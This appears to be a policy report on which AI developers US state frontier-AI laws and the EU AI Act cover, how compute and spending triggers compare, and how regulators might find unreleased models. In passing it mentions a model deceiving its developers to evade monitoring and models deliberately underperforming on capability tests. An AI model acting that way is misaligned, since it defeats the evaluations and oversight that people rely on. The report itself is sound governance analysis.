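The Illinois deadline and penalties come from the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the final law may differ in its details. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. John Bailey compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

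### What the states left out

Earlier versions of these laws would have covered more developers. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes lawmakers made to answer opponents. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, so California needs new legislation to extend it to any developer it misses.

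New York's original law covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model or its output, if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. This rule could have applied to IQuest-Coder, because Ubiquant's team generated some of its data with other companies' frontier models. But the law's main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment replaced that spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definitions don't mention distillation.

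California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could verify this.

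Which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 plan concentrates on stronger duties. It includes an emergency power to shut AI down, baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. Stronger duties would not by themselves extend the law to more developers.

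### The European test

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The American definition differs slightly because it depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do. Suppose a firm trains a model to forecast prices from news, and the model can also write essays and code. In California the firm could argue that it never designed the model for general output, but that argument would be much weaker in the EU.

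The European Commission published guidelines on these terms in July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that figure still isn't general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models that transcribe speech, play chess or video games, or simulate the weather. A game agent such as Lumine 2 probably wouldn't count as general-purpose either. The guidelines show how the Commission will apply the Act, but they don't bind the courts.

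Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Those that release a model under a genuinely open licence can skip most of the documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this higher tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also place a model that used less compute in the tier. Annex XIII lists the criteria for doing so, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

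Designation gives the Commission a flexibility that the American states lack, but it applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission could not use Annex XIII to designate a protein-design model, even if it learned that the model could help someone make a pandemic virus.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. This includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market.

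Covered developers cannot always tell what the law requires of them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of free software, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain. A trading firm with no AI lawyers would find it harder to work out whether it had to report an incident.

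### Six developers compared

The table applies these tests to six developers. "Not covered" means outside the rules for frontier or general-purpose models; other laws may still apply.

| Developer and training compute | American state laws | EU AI Act | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek at V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | not covered | basic duties; more if designated | compute |
| IQuest-Coder, probably a few times 10^24 | not covered | probably basic duties | compute |
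| Trading firm with a general model for internal use, 2 × 10^26 | covered if it has a link to the state | unclear | possibly market placement or jurisdiction |
| The same firm with a price-prediction model, 2 × 10^26 | not covered | not covered | generality |
| Large recommender, perhaps above 10^25 | not covered | not covered | generality |
| Protein-design model, 2.2 × 10^24 | not covered | not covered | generality; also compute in the US |

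Revenue excludes none of the six.

DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, but its training compute was below both the American threshold and the EU's 10^25 presumption. Its benchmark results were close enough to those of the best models of late 2024 that the Commission could have argued for designating it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so DeepSeek does not yet have to meet them for the original V3.

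IQuest-Coder is a less clear case. Its training compute was almost certainly far below the American threshold but above the EU's 10^23 mark. Ubiquant could argue that a coding model's abilities are too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission would probably disagree, because the model also follows ordinary written instructions and its developers trained it on a large amount of general web text.

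### A frontier model that never leaves the firm

The trading firm with a general model trained using 2 × 10^26 operations meets every part of California's definition of a frontier developer. A firm that can afford such a model very probably has more than $500 million in revenue, which would make it a large frontier developer.

Under the law, a firm that kept a model secret would not have to publish a report on it, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party. But the firm would have to put a framework on its website explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Even if it redacted trade secrets, competitors would learn that it had trained a frontier model. It would also have to report incidents, such as the model deceiving its developers to get round their monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

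Where the firm operates also matters. SB 53's definitions don't require a developer to have any link to California, but courts usually presume that a state's laws don't apply to conduct entirely outside it. A New York firm with no staff, chips or customers in California would therefore have a good argument that SB 53 doesn't cover it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is clearer. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. That description might exclude a model for internal use, but the statute's wording covers a model that a firm only develops or operates there.

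The Act doesn't define "operating", however. If traders in Manhattan use a model that runs on chips in Texas, the model is probably operating partly in New York, though the firm could argue that a model operates only where its chips are. It is also unclear whether a trading firm's "gross revenues" are the full value of everything it sells or only the profit on its trades. The difference wouldn't matter for Jane Street but could for a smaller firm.

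Registration would be unusually revealing for a private trading firm. In New York, a privately held large frontier developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It files this statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois has a similar registration rule for large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state, and several large trading firms are in Chicago. The Senate's version also requires the state to publish a list of registered large developers.

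In the EU the result depends on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act. It makes three points that are hard to reconcile:

- If a company builds its own model into an AI system that it sells or puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes using it oneself.
- The duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
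- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

A regulator could say that the last point overrides the exemption for internal processes, because it directly follows that exemption and would otherwise add little. The firm could reply that recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot create duties. The binding articles apply to providers that place a model on the market, and the firm has not supplied its model to anyone. Only the EU's courts can settle which reading is correct.

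If a hedge fund uses a model to choose investments, the model is arguably essential to the service the fund provides to its investors. The Commission's guidelines treat such use as placing the model on the market. A firm that trades only its own money could more plausibly call its use purely internal, unless it also used the model in a way that affected people's rights, such as screening job applicants.

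Neither argument matters if the firm doesn't use the model in the EU. A London firm that trained and ran its model entirely in Britain would probably fall outside all these laws, and Britain has no comparable law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude models not offered to the public.

### Specialised models of any size

The state laws would not cover the same trading firm if it spent its 2 × 10^26 operations on a model that only predicts prices, because such a model fails their test of general output. It would also fall outside the EU's definition, which requires a model to be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that both forecasts prices and understands text would be a borderline case. A language model trained to forecast might still be able to write code, and the definitions don't specify how many tasks make a model general.

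Large recommenders fall outside these laws for the same reason. Meta's GEM is estimated to use roughly 2 × 10^23 operations a day, so it would take about 500 days of training to reach 10^26. Such systems train continuously, so it is also unclear when a regulator should start and stop counting, though that would matter only if recommenders counted as general. Even if Meta has to comply because of its other models, the framework that a large frontier developer must publish covers only its frontier models, so Meta could meet all its duties without mentioning GEM.

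One part of the AI Act applies to recommenders whatever their size. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It would be hard to prove that a recommender does this, because the effects researchers have measured so far are small.

A protein-design model could be the most dangerous of the three specialised models, and it is the clearest example of the legal gap. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making a biological weapon, but only if the help comes from a frontier model. The DNA model Evo 2 used about a fortieth of the compute required to count as one, and it would not meet the law's generality requirement anyway. It also falls outside the EU's criterion for general-purpose models because it doesn't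 generate language, images or video. The AI Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

If a general-purpose agent operated the biology tool, the agent might count as a frontier model, and its developer would have duties. But California's law excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The agent's developer could argue that the biology tool had done the dangerous part.

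### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The California and New York laws both define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A firm that takes an open-weight frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further with 10^24 of its own is therefore probably not a frontier developer in either state, even if the resulting model performs at least as well as the original.

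A frontier model's compute total includes changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Someone could read this as adding the firm's new operations to the original developer's, which would put the firm over the threshold. The requirement that the person has used that much compute makes this reading unlikely. The Illinois Senate's version lacks that requirement and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model using enough computing power, so the broader reading is a little more plausible there.

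California had considered a lower compute threshold for modifications. Under SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced another covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That threshold still would not have covered a firm that added 10^24 operations.

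The EU's guidelines instead normally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for an original with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

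| Original model's training compute | Compute a modifier can add before becoming the provider |
|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (about the size of LongCat-2.0) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| unknown, with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| unknown, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A firm could therefore spend as much compute on improving LongCat-2.0 as DeepSeek spent on the whole of V3 and still not become its provider. A modifier can also do more to a powerful model than to a weaker one before it counts as the provider. This rule fits poorly with the evidence Heim and Koessler cite on how much a model can improve after its main training run. Much of that improvement can come from better tools and instructions, which use hardly any training compute.

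The European rule also applies only if the modified model reaches the EU market. Cognition sells access to its models, so if it had made SWE-2 with more than a third of the compute used to train Kimi K3, it would have a provider's duties under EU law. A hedge fund that made the same changes and kept the model to itself could rely on the arguments about internal use.

### Federal proposals and the 2023 order

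The United States briefly had a federal rule aimed at specialised models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the lower threshold. None of the three state laws has a separate threshold for models trained on biological data.

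The order also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. A trading firm with such a cluster would have had to report it whether the firm used it to train a chatbot or a price-prediction model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has not replaced it. As of 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

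- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up federal evaluations but no binding safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

If the MONITOR Act required approval only at release, a firm that never intends to release its model, such as the trading firm in the table, could train and use a frontier model without ever applying. Government evaluators inside the company could see an unreleased model, but officials would first have to know that the trading firm was an AI company.

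Other proposals could change the state rules. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills based on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate federal framework. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal law should replace the states' rules with a single national set. If Congress replaced them with a law covering only released models, the trading firm would lose the only clear duties it now has.

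## Should the law look at the model's training compute or at the company?

Training compute is the better trigger for regulating an outside developer that trains a large general-purpose model. A trading firm, for example, can work out before a training run whether it will cross a compute threshold, and the threshold is the same in every industry. The best-developed proposal for a company-based trigger would set the threshold at $1 billion a year of spending on general AI research, which could miss that firm altogether. Neither trigger does much about specialised models, which need a rule based on what a model can do or a regulator with the power to designate individual models.

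Some researchers favour well-designed compute thresholds, some think compute is too poor a guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on six practical advantages:

- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous.
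- Compute is a single number that is cheap to calculate.
- With given methods, a developer can't cut compute without making its model worse.
- A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips.
- A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.
- Compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. On optimistic assumptions about prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

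Knowing the figure early is especially useful, because a regulator may want a developer to secure its computers before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a rough proxy for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with its capabilities, which correlate with risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.9, and nothing else connected these quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. If each were 0.7, it would be only about 0.34.

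They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter. A developer above it would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine most of the safeguards it needed. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer could relax its precautions. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

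A regulator also has to choose how far from the frontier to set the compute threshold. Setting it above all existing models focuses regulation on abilities nobody has seen before. Setting it below the frontier leaves a margin of safety but covers many harmless models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the range just below the frontier at 10^24 to 10^25 operations and described a threshold that covers this range as very cautious. DeepSeek-V3, the hedge fund's model, came out later that year and fell within the range, so only the cautious threshold would have covered it.

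### Objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). She concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she identifies real problems but overlooks the limited purpose of a threshold. Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, because nobody has to test those.

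*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as its main example. o1 improved through reinforcement learning and by reasoning for longer before it answered, rather than through the much larger training run many people had expected for OpenAI's next leading model. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below that figure, which supports the critics of compute thresholds on this point.

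Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, suggests two ways to fix compute thresholds. Lawmakers could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California and the EU now do, and perhaps the compute used to run the model. They could also cover any model about as capable as those above the threshold, an idea the article calls "a bit of a fudge".

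*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if the threshold counted the compute used to run a model, the model's status would depend on how people used it. The same model could be above the threshold for a customer who let it reason for a day and below it for one who wanted a quick answer. The paper also argues that the problem should not be exaggerated, because extra reasoning time eventually stops helping. A model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times as much.

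Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what counts towards a model's training compute. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and producing that text takes compute. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, which repeats some of the work. A model that keeps learning after release, as large recommender systems do, has no obvious final total.

Lawmakers can settle such questions, and the AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate training data. But if states settle them differently, one model could be covered in California and exempt in New York. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the exact method hardly mattered, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. The method matters more for a model close to the threshold, such as Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

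Dean Ball had raised another objection in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which argued that a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. American banking law treats banks differently according to their size, and banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers want to use less compute for the same result because compute costs money. If the regulator keeps raising the threshold to match the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which Ball thought already took safety seriously. If the threshold stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry.

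Heim and Koessler accept that as training methods improve, there are reasons both for and against lowering the compute threshold. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold would have to fall to a sixth of its level each year to keep covering the same level of capability. But lowering it would bring in start-ups and universities, which have less money for compliance. Society may also get better at coping with a given capability, in which case the threshold would not need to fall as fast.

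Transformer's main argument is that without some kind of filter, a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the critics' work and concludes that compute thresholds are still useful for screening models but can't be the whole system.

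### How many models would the thresholds cover?

A threshold that covers hundreds of models is a poor filter for a regulator with a small staff. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast the totals. Their central estimates are:

| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 77 models (range 51 to 119) | 165 models |
| Above 10^26 operations | 24 models (range 12 to 38) | 81 models |

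Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar figure for the higher threshold, about 30 models by the start of 2027. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They then assumed that other training runs would be spread out below the largest roughly as they had been in the past, and counted how many models would pass each threshold. The figure fell to about 10 with slower investment and fewer competitors, and rose to about 80 with a boom. Both forecasts extrapolate recent trends, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right.

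These projections are hard to check against what has happened since, because Epoch AI's public list of models at or above 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025. It has 33 entries, plus 22 models that might belong on it. The 33 came out over a little more than two years. To reach 77 by the end of 2026, developers would have to release another 44 in 18 months, about twice the earlier pace. That is plausible, given how many companies have entered the field and how many of the 22 uncertain models may qualify.

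The forecast for 10^26 looks less reliable. Only two models on the list have estimates above that figure, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the list labels the Claude estimate speculative. Kaplan has since disclosed that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high. Unless other companies trained much larger models than Anthropic did, the forecast of 24 may be too high.

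One model on the list, Metabrain, comes from the oil company Saudi Aramco, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI finds such models by reviewing releases from companies known to have many chips, searching leaderboards and looking at popular downloads. These searches would miss a trading firm's unreleased model. Epoch AI also looked for biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found no disclosed examples. When a developer publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates its compute from its test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

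A regulator mostly deals with companies, which are fewer in number than models. The 33 models came from 12 developers. At the same ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, which is a lot for a new AI office but few compared with the number of banks a financial regulator supervises.

Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it. Such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's list is Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Only six models on the list have estimated training compute above that.

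A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the workload manageable, but it gradually stops covering any fixed level of danger. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability falls sixfold. The ratio of the threshold to the compute needed then grows 30-fold each year. Most models from outside developers would fall below the threshold, since these developers usually start behind the leaders.

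### The $1 billion company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model's training compute. Their sample legal text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the text as an illustration and say that lawmakers could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute.

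Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow the idea of supervising companies from finance. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its safe products can suddenly become risky if its internal controls fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI companies are more like banks. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Rules that cover only particular models would not deal with either problem.

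In one of their examples, an AI developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets, the reverse of a trading firm building a frontier model. The danger depends on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff and the other systems connected to it. The company might also own smaller models that no threshold covers. A regulator responsible for the whole company could ask about all of these, though the case of AIG shows that it might still miss the danger.

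The approach would also spare regulators from deciding when an altered model counts as a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on whether any of its models had gained dangerous abilities, and would report major decisions in between. It would have to do so even if it never released a model.

A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long been able to treat connected companies as one, for example through the tests of common control in banking law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that any such attempt would be obvious. The legal argument should work in any industry, and California's law already adds up the revenue of affiliates. The argument that attempts would be obvious doesn't apply to outside developers, because a regulator that has never heard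 of a company won't notice how it is organised.

### Would the company trigger catch outside developers?

The sample text counts research spending only on models trained with extensive, diverse data. The developer must also intend, or be able to foresee, that the model will perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least roughly as well as a typical person. Spending on price prediction, recommendation or protein design does not count.

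The $1 billion sum is also high. At $2 per chip-hour, it pays for 500 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running all year. The table applies the sample text to several developers, using figures from earlier in this report and ignoring questions of jurisdiction.

| Developer | Spends over $1 billion a year on AI? | Research of the right kind? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek in 2024 | uncertain | yes | probably not |
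| Ubiquant's coding team | almost certainly not | probably | no |
| Trading firm with a secret general model, 2 × 10^26 operations | uncertain; the final run costs about $280 million | yes | uncertain |
| Trading firm spending $2.6 billion a year on price prediction | yes | no | no |
| Arc Institute, which built Evo 2 | almost certainly not | no | no |
| Meta | yes | yes, for its language models | yes |

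The uncertainty about DeepSeek comes from the dispute over how many chips it had. The company's own figure would put its spending far below $1 billion, while the outside analyst's guess could bring it close to that amount. A regulator would need the company's accounts to settle the question, but would have little reason to ask for them until the company was famous.

The trading firm with a secret general model is the most important case, because California's compute threshold would cover it if the firm had a sufficient link to the state. The $1 billion trigger would cover it only if experiments, staff and other AI research cost at least $720 million in one year on top of the final training run. If the trigger were lowered to $200 million, the final run alone would be enough, but the law would then also apply to many ordinary AI start-ups.

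The firm with the price-prediction model spends as much each year as Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe would cost. Lawmakers could cover the firm by removing the requirement that the research aim at broad, human-like ability. But the law would then also cover large advertising systems, self-driving cars and weather models, most of which pose little risk of mass harm.

Under a company trigger, Meta's language models would bring the company into the regime, and a regulator could then ask about GEM, the company's advertising recommender, which California's law does not cover. The regulator could also ask about a specialised biology model at any covered company. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about a developer whose strongest model lacks dangerous biological knowledge but could work with a weaker model that has it.

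Their proposal deliberately leaves out narrow systems, and they accept that dangerous capabilities might one day spread to many developers behind the frontier. They write that they do not have "any very good answer" for how to regulate those developers. A separate company-based regime might work if only a manageable number of companies were building systems with these capabilities, but they doubt that the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and might fail without cooperation between countries. They most firmly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

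### The California experts' verdict

Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice in the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) divides possible triggers for regulation into four types: features of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's measured properties, and its effects on society.

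The experts considered generic triggers based on the developer "generally undesirable". A small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by measures such as number of employees. A trigger based on the size of the whole business could cover a large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

Only part of this criticism applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. The experts were warning mainly against the usual measures of a business, such as its number of employees. The $1 billion trigger counts only spending on general AI research, so it would not cover a supermarket chain with a few chatbots. But the point about DeepSeek applies to almost any trigger high enough to exempt start-ups.

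The experts also advised against using training compute alone. They thought that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter, which is very close to Heim and Koessler's position. They wanted regulators to be able to replace both the threshold and the measure itself, in case compute stops being informative.

The laws that followed combine the two approaches. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer if it trains a single model with enough compute, and its revenue then determines how extensive its duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar design, in which one large model triggers duties for the whole company, and call it a possible intermediate step.

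### Triggers based on tested capability

A law could instead apply to any model that tests show has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This approach is closest to what regulators care about, and it could cover a specialised model trained on a few chips. The California experts consider it promising but doubt that current tests are trustworthy enough.

Heim and Koessler explain why testing is difficult. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer, so a failed test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester asked in the wrong way. Developers can choose tests that suit them, and a model might deliberately underperform. Testing cannot start until training has at least begun, so the results come too late for rules about how to prepare for training.

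Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger would discourage companies from looking for danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $1 million, that a firm thinks its model has a 10% chance of showing the dangerous ability, and that complying with the law after a positive result would cost $20 million. The expected cost of testing is $1 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $3 million. If the law applies only after a positive result, the firm can avoid that cost by not testing. A firm that cares about safety or its reputation might still test, but the law would give it a reason not to.

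A separate duty to test would remove most of this incentive, but the law would then need another criterion for which firms must test. Training compute can be that criterion for general models. Specialised models have no equally convenient measure, and a company may never have thought about misuse, as was the case at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Because some systems could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall, it suggests that such a system could qualify for auditing through a separate threshold for its field. It doesn't specify those thresholds.

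The law could also set a separate compute threshold for each field, but Heim and Koessler doubt that this would suit biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a low threshold could cover many developers. The quality of the data also matters more, and there is little evidence that danger rises steadily with compute. But when they wrote in 2024, only one known model was estimated to have passed the threshold of 10^23 operations for biology in President Biden's order. The order would therefore have created little work at first, though it might also have missed the most dangerous tools.

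### Designation by a regulator

Designation lets a regulator consider all the relevant factors together. The European Commission can designate general-purpose models on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that, to designate a model, the Commission must show both that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that they create a systemic risk as the Act defines it. On that reading, a model well behind the frontier could be dangerous but hard to designate.

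Specialised models raise a further difficulty because they may not count as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 operations to train, on the basis of its unusual inputs and outputs and its leading performance in its field. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, and its own guidelines make that unlikely, as they do for Evo 2. Heim and Koessler describe ESM3 as a language model for biology with many applications, which gives the argument some support. It would still be a weak basis for a decision that the developer could challenge in court, as MetLife did with its designation in the United States.

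The regulator also has to know that the model exists. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the European system implicitly relies on officials having a few leading companies to watch. The Commission can examine a model the day OpenAI releases it, but has nothing to examine if a firm keeps its model to itself. A secret model's lack of business users would even count against designating it, since the number of business users is one of the Act's criteria for designation.

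### The four triggers compared

| Trigger | What it misses | What it wrongly includes | What the regulator must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a fixed number | dangerous models that took little compute; specialised models, where the law covers only general ones | large but harmless general models, and more of them each year | the size of the training run, usually from the developer |
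| Yearly spending on general AI research | cheap general models; companies with one large project; specialised developers | big spenders whose models are harmless | the company's AI spending and what the research is for |
| Tested dangerous capability | models that nobody tests, or that pass a poor test | models that do well on a test but couldn't cause harm in practice | which abilities to test for, and how |
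| Designation | models and companies the regulator hasn't heard of | few, if the regulator is careful | that the model exists, and enough evidence to survive a legal challenge |

The first two triggers apply automatically in law, but in practice a company usually has to recognise that it qualifies and say so. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few reported that it did. A recognised frontier developer would find it hard to deny that it trains large models. A trading firm could stay silent without attracting attention, or might not know about the law.

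Compute still has the advantage that a firm's engineers know roughly how many operations a planned training run will take, and that number doesn't depend on what the firm intends to do with the model. A trading firm's spending on general AI research is harder to measure, because the same chips and staff may also work on price prediction.

A law that applies only to companies meeting two conditions covers fewer harmless companies, but misses more dangerous ones, than a law that applies to companies meeting either condition. California's strictest duties require companies to meet two conditions. A law that covered any developer with either a training run above 10^26 operations or $1 billion of general AI research would cover the trading firm with a secret model as well as the biggest AI companies. It would still miss Evo 2, ESM3 and the drug-design software MegaSyn. Covering those would also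 require a trigger for biology, and biologists would first have to agree on which abilities make a tool dangerous.

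## What else could catch a dangerous system from an unlisted developer?

A regulator that has never heard of a company can learn about its AI system from others, such as an employee or the business that rents it chips. Some checks work without identifying the developer. For example, a DNA synthesis company can refuse a dangerous order no matter who or what designed the sequence. As of December 2026, most of these checks either exist for another purpose or cover only part of the problem. A capable model that its developer never releases is the hardest to catch.

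### Records of who is using the chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips, and few companies sell or rent out that many. To bill customers, cloud providers already record how many chips each one uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A government could require them to report any customer that passes a set number of chip-hours.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the computing provider tracks each customer's total usage, without seeing its code or data, and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, which take about 70 million hours on H100 chips, the first warning might come at 7 million hours. The extra cost would be small because providers already have the usage records.

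The records show how much computing a customer does, but not what kind of model it is training. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software would not help much with a trading firm, because training a price-prediction model is also AI training. No one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, although this is easier for small experiments than for a final training run, which needs its chips on one fast network.

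Cloud records also miss companies with their own data centres, such as Jane Street. The chip seller would know about the purchase, and the electricity supplier would know how much power the site used. But power use alone can't show whether the site is training AI or running financial models, and a trading firm could plausibly say it was doing the latter. Chips could count their own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

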